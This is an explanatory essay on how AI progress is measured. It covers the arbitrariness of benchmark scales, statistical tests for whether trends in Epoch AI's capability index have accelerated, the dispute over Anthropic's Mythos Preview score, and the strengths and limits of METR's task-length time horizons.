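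The table shows six invented models, released one a year, on three scales. On scale 1, scores rise by the same amount each year. Scale 2 counts every scale 1 point above 120 twice. Scores on scale 3 double with every 10-point rise on scale 1.

| Year | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 4 |
| 4 | 130 | 140 | 8 |
| 5 | 140 | 160 | 16 |
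| 6 | 150 | 180 | 32 |

All three scales rank the same models in the same order, but the pace multiplier, which compares the last two years with the first two, is 1 on scale 1, 2 on scale 2 and 8 on scale 3. Scale 2 also has a breakpoint in year 3. Converting scale 3 back to scale 1 would make the acceleration disappear. Moving the zero or enlarging every point equally, as Epoch AI did when it adopted the values 130 and 150, can neither create nor remove an acceleration.

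How much this matters for the ECI is less clear. The essay finds that replacing each score with the model's rank gives similar results (correlation about 0.97), and concludes that the exact shape of the curve is a relatively minor issue. The more serious worry is that people write benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. IRT corrects for steeper slopes, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. If that assumption is wrong, part of a change in the tests may show up as a change in the models.

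The newer benchmarks also contain more mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Adding them tilts the index toward the strengths of reasoning models, which arrived at about the same time, and this could explain some of the acceleration in the ECI in 2024. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, as this explanation would predict. But that is a single benchmark, and Epoch AI points out that only about a year of the WeirdML data predates reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The essay calls the evidence far from conclusive.

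Better statistics could fix some of these problems, but they would not produce a unit of capability. If every benchmark had the same slope and curve, each extra unit of ability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. But someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test has odds of 3 to 2, and someone who gets 4 out of 10 has odds of 2 to 3. The first person's odds are 2.25 times as good, yet hardly anyone would call them 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

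### Using the scale anyway

One reply is that a convention can be useful without being natural. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed systematically, but scientists learned a great deal from them before they had a theory of temperature. In addition, Ho and colleagues published their formula in 2025, before most of the results behind METR's estimate existed, so they cannot have chosen it to make Anthropic's progress in 2026 look fast. The publication date is a good answer to a charge of manipulation but a weaker one to the worry about changing tests, because the list of benchmarks changes even though the formula doesn't.

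Researchers can also check for a stretched scale, which bends the trend at a particular score, whatever the date, as scale 2 does at 120. Stretching is a likely cause if each company appears to speed up when its models reach the same score, but an unlikely one if companies with very different scores all speed up in the same month. This check would not detect a tilt toward reasoning models, since many companies released their first ones within a few months of each other.

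Another defense is to test whether the scale helps predict new data. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted each curve to earlier scores and then compared the curve's forecasts with later scores, mainly over the following six months. Predicting later scores is a harder test than fitting past ones, but success supports the scale and the curve together and cannot show which scale is right. In the table above, 10 more points a year on scale 1 is the same forecast as yearly doubling on scale 3.

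The remaining option is to convert index points into something with a meaning of its own. Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had measured time horizons, used about 60 percent of them to fit a formula, and tested it on the rest:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. A formula based only on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. In the index-based formula, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.5 points on today's scale. Epoch AI gave 5 points as a rough guide when it launched the ECI. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting attempted a similar conversion for two Claude models, using AECI scores read off Anthropic's chart.

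Hours of work are easier to understand than index points, but converting points to hours turns a straight line into exponential growth, as going from scale 1 to scale 3 does. Measuring in hours does not show that each extra hour is an equal gain in ability.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead adds human test takers to the 130-to-150 scale, so readers can compare models' scores with people's. The post calls a single scale for humans and AI "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It then splits ability into four skills.

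According to the essay on the y-axis, economic measures are the least bad option. What customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, in a unit everyone already uses. But prices are an imperfect guide to ability because, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, competition from open-source models can push them below the value customers get.

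## Testing whether a benchmark trend has changed pace

Epoch AI explains in its guide to the ECI that the size of an index point is arbitrary, but a rise from 8 points a year to 15 is still meaningful as long as points are the same size along the whole scale. It is hard to show that the slope really changed, because scores scatter around any trend, and people who look for a bend in a dozen scores can usually find one.

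A careful test goes through these steps:

1. Choose which models count.
2. Choose several candidate curves, including a straight line with no acceleration.
3. Fit each curve to the early data only.
4. Measure how far each curve's forecasts miss the later scores.
5. Leave out a model and repeat the comparison, to see whether the same curve still wins.

Steps 3 and 4 are included because a flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line. It can bend toward scores that were high or low by chance, and those bends make its forecasts worse. A simpler approach fits all the data at once and penalizes a curve for each extra parameter. Epoch AI has used both approaches.

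### The break in 2024

For its first study, Epoch AI collected ECI scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted the trend to the 17 that had set a new record. It used two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and chose April 8, 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

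A broken line, made of two joined straight lines, can always fit the data at least as well as a single line. Epoch AI therefore compared them using the AIC and the BIC, two statistics that penalize extra adjustable numbers and for which lower values are better. The single line has two adjustable numbers, and the broken line has four (a starting level, two slopes and a break date). The broken line scored 43.6 on the AIC, against 48.8 for the single line, and 47.0 on the BIC, against 50.4. These gaps correspond to odds of roughly 13 to 1 and 6 to 1 in favor of the broken line, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

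Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the record-setting models, allowing repeats. The broken line scored better in 90 percent of them on the AIC and in about 80 percent on the BIC. In a similar exercise, the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a speedup of 1.85 times or a break in April. The same method gives a 40 percent speedup in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

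The slope before the break averages two very different periods. The record rose from 104 with DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. It then rose by less than one point in almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much longer than three months. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore be the end of a lull after one exceptional model. However, the early scores are too uncertain for a firm conclusion. Gopher's range runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with all scores from before 2023.

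The study also compared the broken line only with a straight one, so it didn't rule out smooth acceleration. If progress had been accelerating smoothly, a broken line would still have fit better than a straight one, but the break date would have had no special meaning.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI filled this gap in April 2026 using four measures: the ECI, METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from several sets of mathematics problems, and one built from WeirdML V2. It took the logarithm of the time horizon, then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, *t* is the time in years since the first model in the data, and the program adjusts the other letters to fit the data.

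| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can change once, with a jump |
| Broken line | Lines that meet at a breakpoint | Can change once, without a jump |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
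| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Rises at a speed that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The last five are all forms of self-accelerating growth.

Epoch AI ran its analysis on four versions of the data, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record into a daily series, which stayed flat between records in one version and rose gradually from each record to the next in the other. The gradual version deals with a problem in counting releases. If a company splits one big upgrade into four small ones, the chart gains three dots and progress can look faster, even though users get the same final model at the same time.

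In the forecasting test for the ECI, a program fitted all eight curves to scores up to June 2024 and recorded how far each curve's forecasts missed the scores of later models. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and forecast again, repeating this until the data ran out. Epoch AI measured the misses over several periods, from the next model alone to the following twelve months, but it had picked six months as the main period in advance, which kept it from later choosing whichever period suited a favorite curve. It squared the misses before averaging them, so one miss of 4 points counted as much as four misses of 2.

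The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Epoch AI checked this ranking by removing one model at a time, or one block of days from the daily series, and ranking the curves again. It treated any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5 percent of these trials as performing about as well. Several of the accelerating curves met that threshold on each of the three measures. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress sped up on these measures, but weak evidence about whether it then settled at a new rate or kept speeding up.

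The reasoning split also relied on the researchers sorting models by whether they were reasoning models, while the other curves used only dates and scores. Nobody could have proposed this split in June 2024, because the first reasoning models came out that September. It describes past progress well but can't be used to predict the next new method.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not recently trained models for such conditions. If so, the speedup depends partly on what companies train for. This is hard to confirm because the WeirdML data cover only a short period.

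None of the five smooth accelerating curves can slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons. It argues that the basic ability of language models had levelled off and that reasoning then lifted overall ability for a while. On this view, the recent growth only looks exponential and will flatten unless another new method arrives. The fit used all the available data, which left no later scores to test it against. Results since then count against an early flattening. The best time horizon rose from under five hours in November 2025 to roughly 17 hours by April 2026, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*. If the S-curve had already passed its midpoint in 2025, later gains should have been smaller, but a later midpoint remains possible.

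### A new training method

The faster trend can be explained without a feedback loop. In late 2024 companies began to release models trained much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. These reasoning models also used more computing power on each question. Epoch AI points out that these changes all came within a few months, so "reasoning model" is a convenient label for all of them and the trend data can't separate their effects.

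AI systems at the time were also unlikely to have doubled the pace of AI research, though they could help programmers with small tasks. In the METR data that Epoch AI used for its first study, the best time horizon in April 2024 was under nine minutes. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first two reasoning models, reached 22 minutes in September. The break in 2024 is evidence that a new method can speed up progress on benchmarks, but it doesn't by itself show that AI was speeding up AI research.

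The break came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. This early date probably doesn't count against this explanation, because a program that requires the two lines to meet cannot fit a jump and has to start the steeper line early. Epoch AI updated the reasoning split in September 2026 and found slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When o1-preview and o1-mini came out on September 12, 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. Extended backward, these lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before there were any reasoning models.

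In the September data, the record for reasoning models rose at a nearly constant rate. It rose at 14.8 points a year over the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 over the next ten months, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If a growing feedback loop had been driving progress after 2024, the rate should have kept increasing. Up to June 2026, the public record looks like one jump followed by a steeper, steady trend.

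### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company later fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

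Anthropic had also estimated how much the slope had changed, and the result depended mostly on where it put the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speedup of 1.9 times. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 on the same scores, a speedup of 4.3 times. Mythos Preview was the only model after the later break, so its score alone determined the new slope.

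Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Some people took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was a one-off.

The simplest explanation for the jump was model size. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd inferred that it was about five times as large. A company can bring progress forward by training an unusually large model, but it cannot make its models five times larger every two months. If size explains the jump, the next few models would fall back toward the old trend line.

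Another possibility was that Anthropic had tuned the model, perhaps unintentionally, to the internal tests that make up most of the AECI. Todd reported that Mythos Preview was roughly on the trend of the public index according to outside estimates, which seemed to support this. But a reader replied that those estimates were converted from Anthropic's own AECI scores, so they were not an independent check. The results differed mainly because they compared Mythos Preview with different models. It was far above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models but close to the trend of the best models from all companies, because Anthropic had been behind.

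The remaining possibility was that a new, faster trend had begun. Todd considered two ways this could happen. AI might have learned general skills that carry over to much longer tasks, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Anthropic said it had interviewed the people responsible and that the gains it could identify came from human research, though it kept the details secret. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were an unusually large training run and either chance or catching up.

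Opus 4.7 was weaker evidence against a new trend than it appeared. It came out so soon after Mythos Preview that the stronger model had little time to help build it, so it could still have landed near the old trend even if Mythos Preview was going to speed up future research. It was also the next model in the existing Opus line, so it would be expected to land near the old trend if Mythos Preview's jump came from its size. Testing for a new trend required seeing whether later models of both kinds also landed above the old one, which nobody could know in April. METR's November estimate, which includes unreleased models, later gave stronger support to a lasting change at Anthropic.

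### The public record through 2026

The table compares the public record with the straight trend for reasoning models, using Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. It leaves out unreleased models.

| Date | Record holder | Score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 154.1 |
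| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 165.2 |

No model beat Claude Fable 5 during the summer, so by September the record was almost three points below the trend, or more than two months behind. Someone who checked then could have argued that progress was slowing. GPT-6 Astra then took the lead, and on November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put its score at 174, five points above Astra's.

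Epoch AI had extended the September trend to January 2027, so we can compare this score with it. For November 9, the trend gives about 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2's score is at the very top of that interval. If the old trend still held, about one new record in twenty would land above the interval. The reasoning trend already contains 13 records, so one result this high is not very surprising. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress but call the score "just one data point".

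The gain over a full year can be measured within a single version of the index. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page listed that model at 153 and the best model at 173. The *Gemini 3 Flash* page listed the same two figures in late November, when the index covered 242 models. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025, so the record rose by 20 points in 51 weeks, or a little over 20 points a year. That is about 1.4 times the reasoning trend of 14 points a year.

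This figure is sensitive to the choice of dates. On November 8, 2025, GPT-5 Pro held the record, with 151 points in the same version. A year later Astra held it, with about 168 points if it was five behind Claude Fable 5.2. That is a gain of 17 points and a pace multiplier of 1.2. If we move both dates nine days later, to November 17, GPT-5 Pro is still the starting point but Claude Fable 5.2 is the end point, so the gain is 22 points and the multiplier is almost 1.6. The public record probably rose faster than its earlier trend in 2026, but we would need several more records to tell a lasting change from a temporary jump that autumn.

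### How a trend test goes wrong

The most basic problem is that there are few data points. In the September data, GPT-4 scores 126, with a 90 percent range from 121 to 130, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at exactly 130 by definition. The pace over the 15 months between them could therefore be anything from zero to about 7 points a year. If removing a single model greatly changes the estimated speedup, there are too few points to measure it.

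Ho and colleagues tested how soon fitting a broken line could reveal a real change. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study, which is sensible because a false alarm does little harm if people then check it. In spring 2026, for example, Mythos Preview looked like a huge acceleration because of one score, which shows why such checks are needed.

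Release timing can make progress appear to slow down or speed up, as it did in the summer and then the autumn of 2026. The lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and models typically held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The steps also became smaller, and frequent small steps make the trend line smoother without making progress faster. Moving the start or end date by a few weeks reveals a timing effect if the result changes.

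A company that trails its rivals can also speed up by catching up. At the end of September 2025, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 146.9 points in the September 2026 data, while GPT-5 led with 150.0. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 162.5. Anthropic's best score had risen by 15.6 points and the overall record by 12.5, so Anthropic appeared to improve about a quarter faster than the field because it had started behind. Catching up is real progress for the company, but it may be easier than discovering something new, and the extra speed should disappear once the company leads.

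This can be checked by adding other companies' models to the trend. Globaia reports that when METR did so in its November assessment, its estimate of the speedup fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. According to METR, the lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic really was behind in 2025, but too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, making Anthropic's lag look larger than it was.

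Choosing a break date after seeing the data makes an acceleration easier to find, because random scatter will look like a bend at some date. Mythos Preview is the clearest example, with a speedup of either 1.9 or 4.3 times depending on the break date. The same problem arises when a program tries 5,000 dates and compares the best fit with a straight line, and the AIC and BIC may not penalize the search enough. One remedy is to choose the date before seeing the data. Another is to run the same search on artificial data with a constant pace and count how often it finds an equally good break.

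The earlier period matters just as much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that AI companies treat it as a warning threshold when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The paper fits a separate trend for each company. It notes that a longer baseline gives a more precise trend, while one that starts in 2024 may be steeper if progress has already sped up. A gain of 20 points a year is 3.3 times the pace of the models before reasoning models, 2.5 times Epoch AI's slope before April 2024 and 1.4 times the recent trend. Five times the trend could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 70 points a year, depending on the baseline.

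Comparing scores from different versions of an index can also mislead. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166, but Epoch AI's November newsletter gave it 169. Comparing the earlier figure with Claude Fable 5.2's 174 would show a jump of eight points instead of five. Epoch AI's new fitting method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but Claude Opus 4.5 went from 150 in September to 152 in November. The index is also sensitive to how it handles perfect scores, according to Tim H (2026) in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On the S-shaped curve behind the index, only a model of infinite ability would get everything right, so the program has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement matters most for the newest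 models, which get the most perfect scores.

A public record shows when companies release models, which may be long after they finish them. Suppose a company improves its models at a constant pace but cuts its delay before release from six months to three over the course of a year. The public would see 15 months of progress in 12 and might conclude that research had become 25 percent faster. A growing delay would have the opposite effect and could hide a real acceleration inside the company. Large jumps after a quiet period may be a sign of such changes, but the dates when training finished would be much better evidence, and companies rarely publish them.

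## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI agents by how long a skilled person needs for the same work, which is a more familiar unit than index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

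### From timed tasks to a horizon

The method has five steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three engineers need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times.
3. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
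5. The lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent are the agent's 50 and 80 percent time horizons.

The curve uses the same logistic function, σ, as the capability indices:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets these results:

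| Task length | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

In the best fit, h is 60 minutes and the slope is 1. The odds of success are therefore h/t, so a task four times as long has a quarter of the odds. The 50 percent horizon is one hour and the 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. Two agents with the same 50 percent horizon can differ greatly in reliability. If the slope were 0.5 instead of 1, the 80 percent horizon would be less than 4 minutes.

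Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 80 percent horizon was about ten times shorter, at 1 hour 10 minutes compared with 12 hours.

### What an hour on this scale means

In a clarification from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa describes the horizon as an amount of human labor that the AI can replace. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

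An agent's chance of success can also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

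Task length is measured by how long the work takes skilled people who are new to the project. METR gave several of its own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. An AI that completes a task rated at two hours may therefore save an experienced employee only ten or twenty minutes.

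The scale has no obvious point that marks human level. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to their human testers, the testers' 50 percent horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early on hard tasks. AI agents passed an hour and a half in 2025, but that is weak evidence of when they matched skilled programmers.

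### Seven months, then four

In the original data, the 50 percent horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's estimate.

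In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows the doubling time METR calculated from each version and the yearly growth implied by the newer figure.

| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
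| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row for version 1.1 borrows the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.

In both versions, the doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, so the new tasks affect the size of the speedup but not whether it appears. For models since 2023, changing the tasks cut the doubling time by a fifth, even though the two sets of models were mostly the same. The estimates for two GPT-4 models fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. As with the ECI, mixing figures from different versions would distort the trend.

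### Running out of long tasks

In May 2026, METR added the last model to its version 1.1 chart, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of roughly 17 hours. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Barry, who has analyzed the data for METR, said the early version also seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic announced in April.

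The method requires tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50 percent beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how the analyst extends the curve. No task in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours. People completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

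The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for its time horizon. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Even if that figure were exact, Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere from almost the same to 13 times as long.

The ceiling matters less when researchers track success on tasks of a fixed length, as *Research acceleration* (2026) does for OpenAI's own research. This measure also saturates eventually.

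### How much depends on the analysis

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Alexander Barry then tested other choices in a note for METR (2026), and most of them lowered the newest models' 50 percent horizons.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
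| Leave out tasks that are public | 40 percent lower for Opus 4.6, but usually within 10 percent for other models |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15 percent lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 25 to 40 percent lower for Opus 4.6 |

The last correction is the least certain. Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Length estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high, because overestimated tasks tend to rank among the longest. Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

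Very easy tasks have a surprising influence on the estimated horizon. Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the new record was strictly better, the estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50 percent horizon but almost doubled the 80 percent horizon.

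The drop when public tasks were excluded came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the model was just good at this kind of work. Either way, five tasks out of more than 200 had a large effect on the result. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours and only 14 tasks were that long.

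At a doubling every 131 days, a 40 percent cut equals about three months of progress. That is too little to overturn a trend that has lasted for years, but it could easily create or hide a change of pace over six months, especially since most of these corrections lower the newest models' results more than those of older models. Barry considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis, often a factor of two in either direction.

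### Must growth become faster than exponential?

If horizons grow exponentially, going from one month to two takes as long as going from one hour to two. Some forecasters doubt that the doubling time will stay constant, because later doublings should be easier than earlier ones. To work for a month, an agent has to make a plan, notice when the plan is failing, correct its mistakes and keep track of what it has learned. An agent that can do all this for a month probably needs few new skills to do it for two.

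Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50 percent. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system could arrive.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. The model is only approximate, since it implies that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and METR found a larger gap.

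Now suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour, then learns to catch and repair some of its fatal mistakes:

| Share of mistakes repaired | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 hour |
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 75% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 10 hours |
| 99% | 100 hours |
| 100% | Unlimited |

If each year of research halves the share of mistakes that go unrepaired, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every year, which is exponential growth. If each year instead adds ten percentage points to the share repaired, that length becomes unlimited within ten years. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but the last few mistakes may be the hardest to eliminate, which would make exponential growth more likely.

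*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes another way an agent's time horizon could become unlimited. A person may be able to divide even a very complex problem into pieces that each take a year, so an agent with a one-year horizon might be able to do anything a human can in that field. But METR does not count a task as long if it splits easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. The argument therefore works only if the agent can also find the right pieces and fit the results together, which may be the hardest part.

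Longer tasks may also be harder in ways that planning and error correction don't address. A one-year research project may depend on an idea that few people would have. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI need not be constant. They analyzed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

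If difficulty rose just as little between one-month and one-year tasks, time horizons would grow faster than exponentially over that range even if AI ability improved at a constant pace. That growth would not show that AI was speeding up AI research.

Most of the distortion between 2 and 30 minutes seems not to have affected METR's own estimates. METR assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, and the resulting horizons almost exactly match Nguyen and Fithian's separate estimates of ability once both are on the same scale. METR's chart has therefore tracked AI ability more accurately than it has tracked the length of tasks AI can complete.

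### What would confirm it

If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15 percent less time. Three doublings then take 10.3 months, against 12 at a constant pace. That difference of less than two months of progress is smaller than the effect of some of Barry's corrections. Six doublings take 16.6 months instead of 24, and that difference would be hard to miss.

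A 12-hour horizon, however, would grow to 96 hours after three doublings and to 768 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, after six. Testing the claim properly would require many tasks of that length, with measured human completion times for a good share of them. Researchers would also have to test old and new models on the same tasks and check that difficulty kept rising steadily with length. If doubling times shortened at only one company, that company might just be catching up.

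The existing data do not settle the matter. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of growth curve to version 1.1 of the data and found that they described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Version 1.1 lacks the earliest models, and including them might have ruled out some of the curves.

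One forecast of faster-than-exponential growth has already failed. The *AI 2027* scenario included a line on which the 80 percent horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, a reply to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, cited GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against that line. GPT-5.2, released in December, reached only 55 minutes. These results are evidence against a very early takeoff in horizons, but a curve that bends upward later would have looked much the same in 2025.

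### The dispute over cost

METR's headline figure doesn't account for the price of an agent's work. Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model can process, but METR checks that they were high enough for the agent to show what it can do. A company can therefore lengthen its model's horizon partly by letting it use more computing power on each task.

Ord argues that the cost of the longest tasks is rising exponentially as well. If so, part of the trend reflects larger budgets, and an agent may be able to complete a long task but cost more than paying a person to do it. Suppose that an agent completes a one-hour task for $10, and that every time its horizon doubles, the cost of a task at that length triples. After six doublings it can complete a 64-hour task for $7,290, or $114 for each hour of human work, which is more than the wage of an engineer paid $100 an hour. If the cost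 per task had only doubled each time, the hourly cost would have stayed at $10.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied that the trend barely slows when spending is capped. Under the cap, an agent may spend only a fixed fraction of what a person would charge for the task, and any run that exceeds the limit counts as a failure. If bigger budgets had produced most of the growth, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow much more slowly under the cap.

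The two positions are partly compatible. The most expensive runs can get more expensive every year while the price of any given ability falls, because newer models do the same work with less computing power. Redwood's reply is more relevant to past progress, since it directly removes the effect of rising budgets. Ord's concern applies more to the future, because companies cannot multiply their spending on each task forever, and the trend would slow if recent gains depended on that growth in spending. The capped trend is also the better guide to the feedback loop, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a cheap agent but only a few of one that costs more than its staff.

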